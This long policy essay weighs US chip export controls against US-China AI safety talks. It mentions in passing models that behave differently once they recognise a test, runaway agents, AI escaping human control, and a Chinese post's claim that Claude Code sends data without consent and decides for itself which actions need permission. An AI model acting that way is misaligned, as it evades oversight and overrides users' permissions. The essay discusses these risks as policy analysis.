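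He cites a Cold War precedent for this combination. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, he recalls that the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code. Neither country wanted a thief or a rogue officer to use one, and they could work together to prevent this without helping each other build more weapons.

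The November 2026 rule on overseas rentals and smuggling moved American policy toward McGuire's position. But Chinese developers can still rent chips located in the United States, a gap he had pointed out in the podcast.

### What the figures mean

McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States and claims that much tighter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He also says that AI models double in capability every four months. Taken literally, this would make the leader's models 4 times as capable with an eight-month lead, about 23 times with an 18-month lead, and 64 times with a 24-month lead. Capability has no single scale, so these multiples only illustrate why he calls such a lead an eternity.

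A lead of that size would also take time to build. Suppose tighter controls cut Chinese progress to half the American speed. The lead would then grow by half a month every month, so it would take 20 months to reach an 18-month lead and 32 months to reach a 24-month lead. Counting from May 2026, the lead would reach 24 months in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The US government would have to keep the controls tight throughout, although it has changed course several times since 2022, and during those years the two countries would face increasingly capable systems without agreed limits.

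McGuire is confident that controls can do this because he estimates that in 2026 China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms. At the Council on Foreign Relations briefing he said that Chinese chips are about an eighth as good as American ones and that China makes about a tenth as many. Together those figures imply a little over 1 per cent, so the 2 per cent estimate is at the high end of his own range. In the podcast he compares only the two leading chip companies and puts Huawei's output at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

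These are estimates of what China makes, but Chinese developers use much more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). If that is right, enforcing the November rule well could remove a large part of the supply. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute of its own to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

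McGuire admits that distillation works against his argument. As American models improve, a Chinese developer can learn more from their answers, and can do so with fewer chips. He still expects the gap to widen, because distillation replaces only part of the training and doesn't supply the chips needed to run the finished model for users. He sees distillation as another reason to tighten the controls.

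### China's record on arms control

McGuire is convinced that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which in his view taught American and Soviet leaders to fear a catastrophe they might cause together. He adds in the podcast that China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after other countries began signing it.

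Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has a similar impression. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a "trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). A call between the two foreign ministers in November 2026 gave a small sign of the same reluctance. The State Department said they had discussed denuclearisation, but China's account did not mention it, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

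McGuire also calls China's compliance with its existing arms control commitments poor, but he gives no example. He gives little weight to the 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, because he thinks this is the only military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The broader but loosely worded understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is only weak evidence against his view.

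The nuclear record also gives reason to doubt McGuire's remedy. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States since its first test in 1964, but this did not make it want an agreement. If anything, weakness made it more suspicious of limits proposed by the stronger country. McGuire could answer that nuclear inferiority is easier to tolerate, because even a small arsenal deters an attack if some of it would survive. A country whose power grid and banks are vulnerable to a rival's much better hacking systems may have no such protection.

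### Supporters in industry, the administration and Congress

Anthropic recommends a similar policy for a different reason. Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan and China, describes a memo the company published in May 2026. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less safety work, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead would give American developers time to be careful, even if China never agreed to anything. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

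In the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is closest to McGuire's. He said the biggest AI risk to the United States is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and Domino Theory quotes him as doubting that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead. A week before the release of the November rule, which his department helped write, he complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long to restrict certain Nvidia chips (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

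Bessent also presents the dialogue on AI risk as something to pursue while the two countries compete. But he has not said that he wants the lead in order to negotiate limits later, which is the aim that makes McGuire's plan a safety policy. Trump is less committed even to the controls. He suggested in November that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. By the calculation above, China would get them about when the pressure was expected to work.

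Congress has been pressing for tighter controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that he said China had exploited for years, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that he cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case at his committee's hearing on Chinese theft of American AI earlier in the year. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach more controls to the annual defence bill.

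Members of Congress disagree more about the talks. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal says a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, while the Republican senator James Lankford wants one that leads to "some kind of international agreement".

### Would China agree, or race?

Events in spring 2026 partly tested McGuire's idea. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals led officials to explore reviving the talks. Beijing worried that American companies would develop powerful cyber systems, deny China access to them and leave its telecom networks and infrastructure exposed, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. That worry gave Beijing an incentive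 to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

So fear of American AI can lead China to negotiate, but Washington was frightened too. Sullivan says the Trump administration had shown little interest in an AI dialogue until then. The talks have produced only plans to compare testing methods and an incident channel that was not yet working in mid-November. Neither restricts what China builds. McGuire could reply that an eight-month gap is too small to achieve more, which is hard to test until the gap is much wider.

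China can also respond to fear without making an agreement. DigiChina expects the country, which sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, to speed up its own work on them. China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle*. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. If he is right, a wider technological gap would make them trust an agreement less, even though they would need it more.

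CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Investors seem to agree, since shares in China's largest chip manufacturer rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November rule. McGuire's side has a good answer, which is that China wants its own chips anyway. Xi told Trump so in May, when American chips were on offer, and Rush Doshi, who staffed Biden's meetings with Xi, says Xi told Biden much the same. McGuire thinks China is losing ground despite this effort. He says Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and that Huawei's own plans imply it will be 17 times worse in two years.

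Retaliation is a stronger objection. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in cars, electronics and weapons. The restrictions nearly halted American and European car production, according to Heidi Crebo-Rediker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing. The truce that followed rested on a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals, The Business Times reports. McGuire considers this a bad bargain, because China kept its licensing rules for rare earths while the United States stopped updating its chip controls. But Crebo-Rediker expects the dependence on Chinese rare earths to last. Until it ends, China can respond to maximum pressure with serious economic damage, and a president may give up before the gap reaches 18 months.

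### Why would the United States bind itself?

A large lead would also change what Washington wants. McGuire expects an agreement to place "modest constraints" on American AI, yet he says China would have little leverage in the negotiations. In the podcast he describes the largest possible lead as the enduring aim of US policy and says that being further ahead is always better. A government that followed this rule would never reach a point where it should slow down. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject the goal of slowing down outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Trump has already said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

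McGuire's best reply starts from a danger he thinks the countries share. The United States could be two years ahead and still be attacked by terrorists using a Chinese open-weight model, so it would have reason to accept some limits of its own in exchange for limits on such models. A long lead would also make caution easier, because a three-month pause uses up more than a third of an eight-month lead but only an eighth of a 24-month one.

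That explains why the United States could safely show restraint, but China would still need a reason to believe that it would. McGuire relies on superior American models to detect and punish Chinese cheating. China, with weaker models, could do neither if the Americans cheated, and a wider gap would leave it even less able to. Washington could reassure Beijing with the published rules and outside audits that CCTV asked for, but it would have to offer them voluntarily, because China could no longer insist on them.

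## The view that controls and safety talks should run on separate tracks

McGuire would use chip controls to push China towards an agreement that limits its AI. Other analysts agree with him that safety talks should not change the controls, but they don't think the talks need to end in an agreement. They expect China and the United States each to reduce the risks of AI because those risks threaten them at home. Officials could then decide chip policy on its merits while specialists from both countries exchange information on safety, and neither government would have to make concessions in return for the other's safety measures.

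### AI safety in parallel

The name "AI safety in parallel" comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Matt Sheehan (2026). He thinks a meaningful binding agreement is probably impossible for now. But each government can develop AI while guarding against its dangers, because it considers both essential to its own security. The most important decisions would then be made within each country.

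Sheehan says the talks should aim to make the systems built in both countries safer and to show each government which precautions its rival takes or neglects.

Nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so Sheehan cares less about the two countries adopting the same measures than about both getting better at AI safety. They could share warnings of new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, while non-official experts discuss less sensitive subjects in Track II dialogues. He expects both countries to learn something. Frontier safety research is more established in the United States, but China has spent four years building a system in which developers register and test their models, and experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan says this didn't dramatically slow innovation. He wants Americans to study how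 the system works without copying the parts that conflict with free speech.

Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety testing will assume that the rival has abandoned safety to win the race, and they may take fewer precautions themselves. Better information can correct that assumption if it is wrong. But if American officials learned that Chinese developers hardly test at all, they would have a better reason to hurry than before.

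Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus. This protects the talks, because a dialogue meant to produce a treaty tends to end when the treaty fails, while specialists who meet to compare test methods can keep meeting.

### Confidence without trust

Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants each to gain confidence in how well the other understands the technology and its risks, not in the other's intentions.

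Suppose a Chinese official says that his government takes a risk "very seriously". The Americans can't take his word for it, but they can ask questions. If the risk is that models behave differently once they recognise a test, a specialist who had worked on it could say which methods had failed and what the team tried next, while an official reciting a brief would soon run out of answers. Sheehan thinks this difference often becomes obvious in conversation, and that noticing it, together with a sober view of China's interests, helps predict what China will do.

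He grants that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action. A government can send its best researchers abroad and ignore them at home, or understand a danger and accept it to move faster. The conversation also reveals little about a company that sent nobody.

Sheehan rejects offering China looser chip controls in return for more work on safety. He argues that the problem keeps changing, so progress takes a sustained desire to solve it, and a country that works on safety only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only chips, he would walk away. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), his colleague Scott Singer also rejects "chips for safety" and wants narrow talks on the extreme risks that neither government can contain alone.

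The point about half-heartedness is convincing for testing and research, but less so for a simple prohibition. A developer who tests a model only to satisfy a foreign government can pick easy questions and stop as soon as the model passes, and outsiders would struggle to notice. But a government that resents its promise not to release a model's weights can still keep it, and anyone can see whether the weights are online.

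### Does each country act for its own sake?

Chinese institutions have done some safety work without an American concession. Singer cites Shanghai AI Lab, which built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review that draws on the research group Concordia AI. In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework, in the same week that its foreign ministry attacked Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI. The new material covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from the strongest models, and the possibility that a system could learn to improve itself, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek report of a Guardian article.

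But China gives up little by publishing papers and frameworks. It would give up more by ending open-weight releases, because free downloads have helped Chinese models spread around the world. Tech Policy Press described a move towards closed models, and a Sinica Podcast episode in July discussed reported talks between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu that could change how Chinese companies release weights. If Beijing goes through with this, it will be doing for its own reasons something that American officials might have offered chips to get.

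However, self-interest gives a government reason to cooperate only on the dangers it worries about, and Kyle Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Beijing's worries differ from those of American AI companies. He sees limited signs of growing concern about large-scale threats, especially cyberattacks. But Chinese policymakers worry more about fake videos of political leaders, chatbots that make users dependent, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. They also seem to think AI that can rapidly improve itself is a long way off. Chinese companies hold that view partly because they have so little compute.

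The case for separate tracks is weaker if scarce chips make Chinese developers feel that the worst dangers are remote. The controls would then reduce the motive for parallel action, even if nobody mentioned chips in the safety talks.

Beijing cannot count on Washington's motive either. Enikos reports that in the week China published its framework, Trump called the fear that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax.

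### The Brookings rules for separating the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's word "parallel" and turn the idea into rules for the official dialogue:

- The two sides do not negotiate. Neither makes its own testing or restraint depend on the other's.
- Chip controls and Chinese access to the leading American models stay off the agenda.
- Technical experts from the relevant agencies attend, whatever the rank of the officials who lead the delegations.
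- Neither side uses the talks to limit Chinese models or to make Chinese developers give up open weights.

The ban on negotiating still allows the two governments to announce a shared view, as they did in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons. It rules out a trade in which China restricts its open models in exchange for better chips. Governments can discuss export controls or international regulation in another forum.

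The rule about experts responds to a mismatch at the 2024 Geneva meeting. MacCarthy and Schonander feared the mismatch could happen again, and they mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. If he came, they would want Washington to send officials of comparable rank as well as its specialists. Sheehan's method also depends on specialists attending, since a politician can't show whether his country knows how to test a model.

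The United States gives up the most under the last rule. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the two sides discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem, but would not let American officials press China to restrict such models. Beijing would resent the pressure, and Washington doesn't restrict American open models itself. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value".

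The rule has to bind the restricting country too. Otherwise, China would have to leave its complaint about chips out of the talks, while the United States could use them to limit what Chinese AI can do, which is also the purpose of the chip controls. Beijing would then be right to treat each safety proposal as one more control. Under the rule, if an American evaluator finds that a Chinese model helps too readily with biological weapons, the United States can explain how to train better refusals but can't demand that the developer withhold the model.

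McGuire could accept the rule about chips but not this one, because he wants the dialogue to lead eventually to constraints on China.

In practice, safety can be hard to separate from competition, because a real precaution may also slow a competitor down. For example, two months of testing before release would make a Chinese model safer, but would also give American companies two months to sell their own models before it came out. The United States would look more sincere if it proposed only measures it already required of American developers.

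### Giving the two jobs to different institutions

American officials who restrict chips may be unwelcome at safety workshops, but the essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that this matters less than it seems, because different people usually handle the controls and the safety talks. Its author, who works on export controls, is replying to Zilan Qian's argument that calling the controls "AI safety" damages safety work with Chinese partners.

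The essay places the US government and the research organisation RAND on the restricting side, and names METR, an American group that tests AI models, and Concordia as leading the engagement. Chinese researchers may doubt the good intentions of someone who designs chip controls and still work well with a group that has no part in the controls. The author ranks controls combined with engagement as the safest policy, controls alone second, and engagement alone last, but admits that controls slightly hinder engagement.

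He compares this to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. In that case, cooperation was part of what countries received in return for restraint.

The division of labour is also less tidy than the essay suggests. RAND itself published advice on talking to Beijing in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Inside the US government, Bessent has done both jobs. He wanted Nvidia chips restricted faster and, according to HeadTopics, he also discussed the incident channel with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September. The two men extended the trade-war truce in the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come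 on Sept 28*.

The argument for separate tracks holds for workshops and research exchanges, which private groups can run, but not for an incident channel. Only governments can operate an incident channel, and the Chinese official who receives a warning will know it comes from the government that wrote the chip rules.

### Can Washington separate what Beijing sees as one policy?

The reaction to Amodei's essay gives some evidence of how much the presentation of a safety proposal affects China's response. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that American AI executives and employees had already raised the idea of slowing AI in June and July. Chinese media gave it some coverage, but it drew no official statement. The official attacks came only after Amodei combined the idea with chip controls, and they mostly concerned how he wrote about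 China and hardly addressed the slowdown itself.

The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's plan was more detailed than the earlier statements and appeared less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. But Sheehan and Zhuang also found that much of the wider Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical without rejecting the idea. Some doubted Amodei's motives, others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, and some influential policy experts expressed interest. This suggests that a safety proposal is better received in China when it is not combined with a chip proposal.

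Keeping controls and safety talks separate is harder for a government than for an essayist, because the government carries out both policies and Chinese readers can connect them. Chinese state newspapers described Amodei's plan as first holding Chinese companies back, then using the lead to write the global rules. They could say the same of the White House even if it never mentioned chips and safety in the same speech. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, see a contradiction between Washington's wish to discuss shared risks and its treatment of China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. They also criticise their own government for not having said publicly what it wants from the talks.

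Even so, officials have kept the subjects apart in meetings, at least in public. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said Trump and Xi did not discuss chip controls when they met in May, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. In September he called the most advanced chips "crown jewels" that were not part of the trade negotiations. HeadTopics reports that Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen and China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, though neither shows what the leaders said in private.

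Trump has been less careful about timing. According to US media reports, he had put off tougher chip limits. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. If a summit can delay a chip rule, Beijing has reason to think that good relations will help it get chips, even if the safety delegations have agreed to keep chip controls out of their talks.

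Separate tracks can still work if Beijing sees the two policies as related, as long as it finds the talks useful while it resents the controls. A dialogue that asks for no concessions easily meets that condition, and Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre in Shanghai, argued after the May summit that the value of dialogue lay in continuing it despite the differences. Paul Triolo is more doubtful. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he warns that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes makes technical talks harder.

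The case for separate tracks is weakest when the safety information is itself about chips, for example when officials have to trace a runaway AI agent to a rented data centre.

### What if the risks grow faster than the talks?

Parallel action has a limit that better meetings wouldn't remove. Suppose a precaution costs a country $c$ in money and lost speed. It prevents harm worth $h$ at home and $a$ abroad. A country that considers only its own interests takes the precaution if $h > c$. If both countries are in the same position and both take it, each pays $c$ and gains $h + a$, so both are better off whenever $h + a > c$. Acting separately, they will miss every precaution for which

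$$h < c < h + a.$$

If a delay costs a country 10 and prevents damage worth 7 in each of the two countries, neither government will delay on its own, although if both did, each would avoid damage worth 14 at a cost of 10. Inexpensive tests that catch embarrassing faults don't have this problem, because self-interest is reason enough to run them. A long pause in development probably does have it. A country that pauses alone falls behind its rival, and that loss largely disappears if the rival pauses too.

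Sheehan's second aim can help lower $c$, because a government that learns its rival is testing carefully will expect to lose less by doing the same. But the rival's past care does not guarantee that it will stay careful.

Modest talks may still be the best available. Chan told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If so, asking for one would achieve nothing, and the two countries could lose their exchange of test methods. RAND adds that cooperation in a later emergency might depend on contacts made now, because experts who already know each other have some basis for judging what the other side tells them.

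The gradual pace that MacCarthy and Schonander prefer is harder to defend. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue in May 2026, and six months later the incident channel was still not working. McGuire estimates that models double in capability every four months, so they would have become nearly three times as capable over that period.

Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He doesn't say what should prompt the change. One sign would be a government skipping a precaution it considers necessary because it expects the other to skip it too. Bessent came close to this when he said the United States could not pause because China would not.

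## The view that restriction undermines cooperation

Separate tracks only work if China keeps cooperating on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. Many people in China doubt that this can last, and so do some American critics of the controls. They argue that the restrictions give Beijing reason to distrust Washington's safety proposals. Some add that the controls barely slow China, so the United States damages cooperation for little benefit. These critics don't all want the same remedy, and the Chinese post that set out terms for the September 2026 talks did not ask Washington to lift its chip controls.

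### The terms Beijing signalled

On 30 August 2026, less than four weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic titled *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic has caught the American disease". The Center for American Progress took the phrase "genuine security threat" from this post. Officials often use the account to signal policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), though its posts are not government statements.

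Much of the post concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The writers accuse it of sending data to remote servers without users' consent and of deciding for itself which actions need permission. They ask who should define the safety boundary for frontier models, and recall an earlier essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to control the AI supply chain and keep chips from their adversaries. They conclude that American proposals to control frontier models would make China accept an order that American companies helped to define.

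Yuyuan Tantian then sets out two principles for the talks:

- **Separate real security threats from technological competition.** The writers object to Americans calling Chinese models a threat when the models are merely cheaper and more open. They would accept joint testing and joint limits for capabilities that could do serious harm, as long as both countries draw the line together and nobody secretly interferes with ordinary research and business.
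- **Apply the rules to American companies first.** Before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks, Washington should investigate its own developers. It should make public how they identify users and what they use this for, and have outsiders audit them.

Chris McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control and to resist it, so the post's acceptance of joint limits is notable. The post isn't binding on anyone, but it at least treats limits as open to discussion.

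Critics of restriction also have a fair point that American rules are less strict than China's. They note that the US executive order on frontier models made participation voluntary and gave the government 30 days of access before a release, down from 90 in a draft. China requires a security assessment and registration before any public release, and more than 700 generative models had completed this by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* But Chinese companies also fall short on safety reporting. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke (2026) cites in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

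*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) describes an interview in which China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said the two governments held "the first AI Dialogue" during Xi's visit in September. Taken literally, the demand that Washington first prove its rules work would have ruled out substantive talks that month. Either Beijing did not consider the meeting substantive, or the condition was an opening position.

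Washington could satisfy both principles without selling China more chips. The post mentions chips only when it describes Amodei's essay. The omission may be tactical, since the Chinese columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, lists access to technology and easing export controls among the issues China "truly cares about".

### Security as a pretext

Xi had made a similar complaint in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. AI safety was one of the four main themes of his speech, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, by Xiao Qian (2026) of Tsinghua CISS. Xi said AI must always stay under human control. Thorbecke also quotes him opposing "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". China's foreign ministry made much the same charge against the chip rule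 in November.

Xi's two statements are compatible, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still object when a rival calls its progress a danger. Kendra Schaefer makes this distinction on Trivium China's podcast, saying that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Thorbecke concludes that the United States needs to convince Chinese officials that safety is not "another name for holding China back" more than it needs to convince them that AI is risky.

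State media were blunter after Amodei called in September for slowing AI while tightening the chip controls. According to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*, a Global Times commentary called it a fantasy to discuss global AI safety while containing China. The commentary argued that China supplies too much of the world's AI to be left out, and that splitting the industry would make a loss of control more likely. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily compared the American companies' proposed coordination to a club whose "membership rules have been drafted before the guest list".

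The official tone can change quickly. On 19 September Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：用Anthropic等于把数据交给美国* reported a Yuyuan Tantian post accusing Amodei and others of wanting to slow only the companies catching up with them. Eight days later, after the Washington summit, the same account wrote that both countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI, including the risk of losing control of it, according to Bloomberg's *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI*. Washington had not lifted its chip controls in between. Anger in Chinese state media is therefore a poor measure of how much the controls harm cooperation, because it also depends on what Beijing wants from the next meeting.

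### Chinese scholars on trust and advantage

Scholars outside government have explained more carefully why restrictions might make cooperation harder. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while in Chinese diplomacy trust more commonly has to exist before cooperation starts. From the Chinese perspective, working together on sensitive technology without trust can seem riskier than not cooperating at all.

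If she is right, Americans may misjudge the effect of their proposals. An American official might suggest comparing test methods as a modest way to build confidence, while a Chinese official might first want to know why a country that restricts China's access to chips is asking about Chinese models. Xiao writes that both sides judge any joint project by whether it would give the other an advantage.

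But Xiao thinks safety cooperation can begin without trust. In her view, AI is changing the older Chinese view because accidents and misuse can cross borders before governments have repaired their relations. She considers strategic trust unrealistic and recommends limited technical work, such as exchanging information about system failures. Her position is close to Matt Sheehan's, although she gives more weight to the political conditions.

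By September, Xiao had turned those conditions into advice for both governments. She asks them to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue, to stop treating every development in AI as part of their rivalry, and to protect contacts between experts. She wants researchers to be able to attend a workshop without fearing that it will make later travel harder. A larger quota of Nvidia chips would not help them get visas.

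In November the Commerce Department released its rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, against her advice. Waiting a few weeks would have done little harm, but the advice is harder to follow as a general policy. With several summits and rounds of talks in one year, officials would seldom find a free week for a new restriction. Beijing could also schedule a meeting to delay a restriction it expected.

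Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan University centre CGAIG, is more concerned with the competition itself. She describes a paradox in which the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they agree on common guardrails. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises her argument, which follows the logic of a security dilemma. The United States restricts chips to protect itself. China takes this as a threat and speeds up its own chip and AI programmes. Washington sees the faster progress as confirming its fears and adds restrictions. As the cycle continues, developers in both countries have less time for testing.

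McGuire would answer that Cai's paradox assumes a close race. If one country's lead became large enough, the other could no longer respond by speeding up. Building that lead would take years, though, and the paradox would apply until then.

Cai asks for common guardrails rather than an end to the controls, and she sets three conditions. Both sides should exchange information on incidents, tests and detection of fake media, because China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems designed by the United States alone. Talks should focus on high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command. Countries in the Global South should have a say in governing AI. In May she also warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services, and six months later Washington restricted cloud services.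 The exemption for recommender systems spares one civilian use, but a Chinese hospital company that rented enough chips abroad would still need an American licence.

Other Chinese experts saw room for cooperation despite the controls. According to AI Safety in China, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for joint work on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao notes that the two governments had made some progress on AI, beginning with the Geneva meeting in May 2024, even as their technological competition intensified (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). He wants them to build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons by agreeing on more detailed red lines and bringing in other nuclear powers. His examples of progress are few, but they are evidence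 that cooperation is possible under restriction.

### American critics of the controls

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at Stanford and the Asia Society, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former senior US intelligence official, criticise the controls mainly for failing to serve American interests. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. They think the restrictions may have caused this by pushing China to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient industry and give its models away. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

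Graylin and Rosenwasser make a similar argument about the order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that users anywhere could download and run it. Shortly afterwards the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They believe that the order made foreign governments see dependence on American AI as a risk, and that reversing the order later did not restore their trust. This could weaken safety cooperation, since Washington has less influence over precautions in countries that run Chinese models on their own machines.

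Charles Sun argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) that tighter controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capabilities because they deepen the dependence on scarce resources behind that drive. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), written after a visit to the Shanghai conference, likewise describes a Chinese AI industry that is developing ways to work around its shortage of compute.

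Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" despite the same narrow gap. It says Chinese developers have kept close because of their talent, their skill at exploiting loopholes and their copying of American models through distillation. Both explanations fit the gap, and the OpenRouter figures don't help to choose between them, because customers may pick a model for its price or because they can download it. Judging the controls requires knowing how large the gap would have been without them.

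Paul Triolo warns that talk of theft and loopholes gets in the way of technical exchanges. His warning applies whatever the answer, and Anthropic's explanation is a good example of such talk. Anthropic would like Chinese engineers to take its warnings about AI seriously, but an engineer who helped build a strong model will read that the model owes its strength partly to cheating.

ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* suggests that this is already a problem. It describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in September 2026. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone, and that he stays at DeepSeek because it releases its work openly. Commenters mostly agreed, and some dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI risk as alarmism. ChinaTalk concludes that the Chinese people in closest contact with American AI researchers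 are starting to see those researchers as motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. One popular post and its comments may not represent Chinese AI engineers in general, but the engineers' views matter because they would have to apply any safeguard the two governments agreed on.

### Do export controls count as AI safety?

In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian argues that the label damages safety work with Chinese partners. According to the reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she described American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals or assumed that they supported it. She asked why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research.

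The author of the reply agrees that the researchers were naive, and reconstructs the reasoning that misled them:

1. AI safety aims to reduce threats to humanity's survival, which everyone wants to avoid.
2. These threats grow as powerful AI spreads, and export controls limit the spread.
3. The controls therefore reduce the threats.
4. Everyone should therefore support the controls.

On this view, the first three steps of the argument hold but the fourth does not. Export controls affect who has powerful AI as well as how many people have it, so they benefit those who have chips at the expense of those who don't. People can agree that it would be safer for fewer people to have powerful AI and still disagree about who those people should be. The controls also attract supporters who care little about human survival, including protectionists and people who regard China as an enemy. A Chinese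 researcher may therefore accept the whole argument about risk but oppose the policy.
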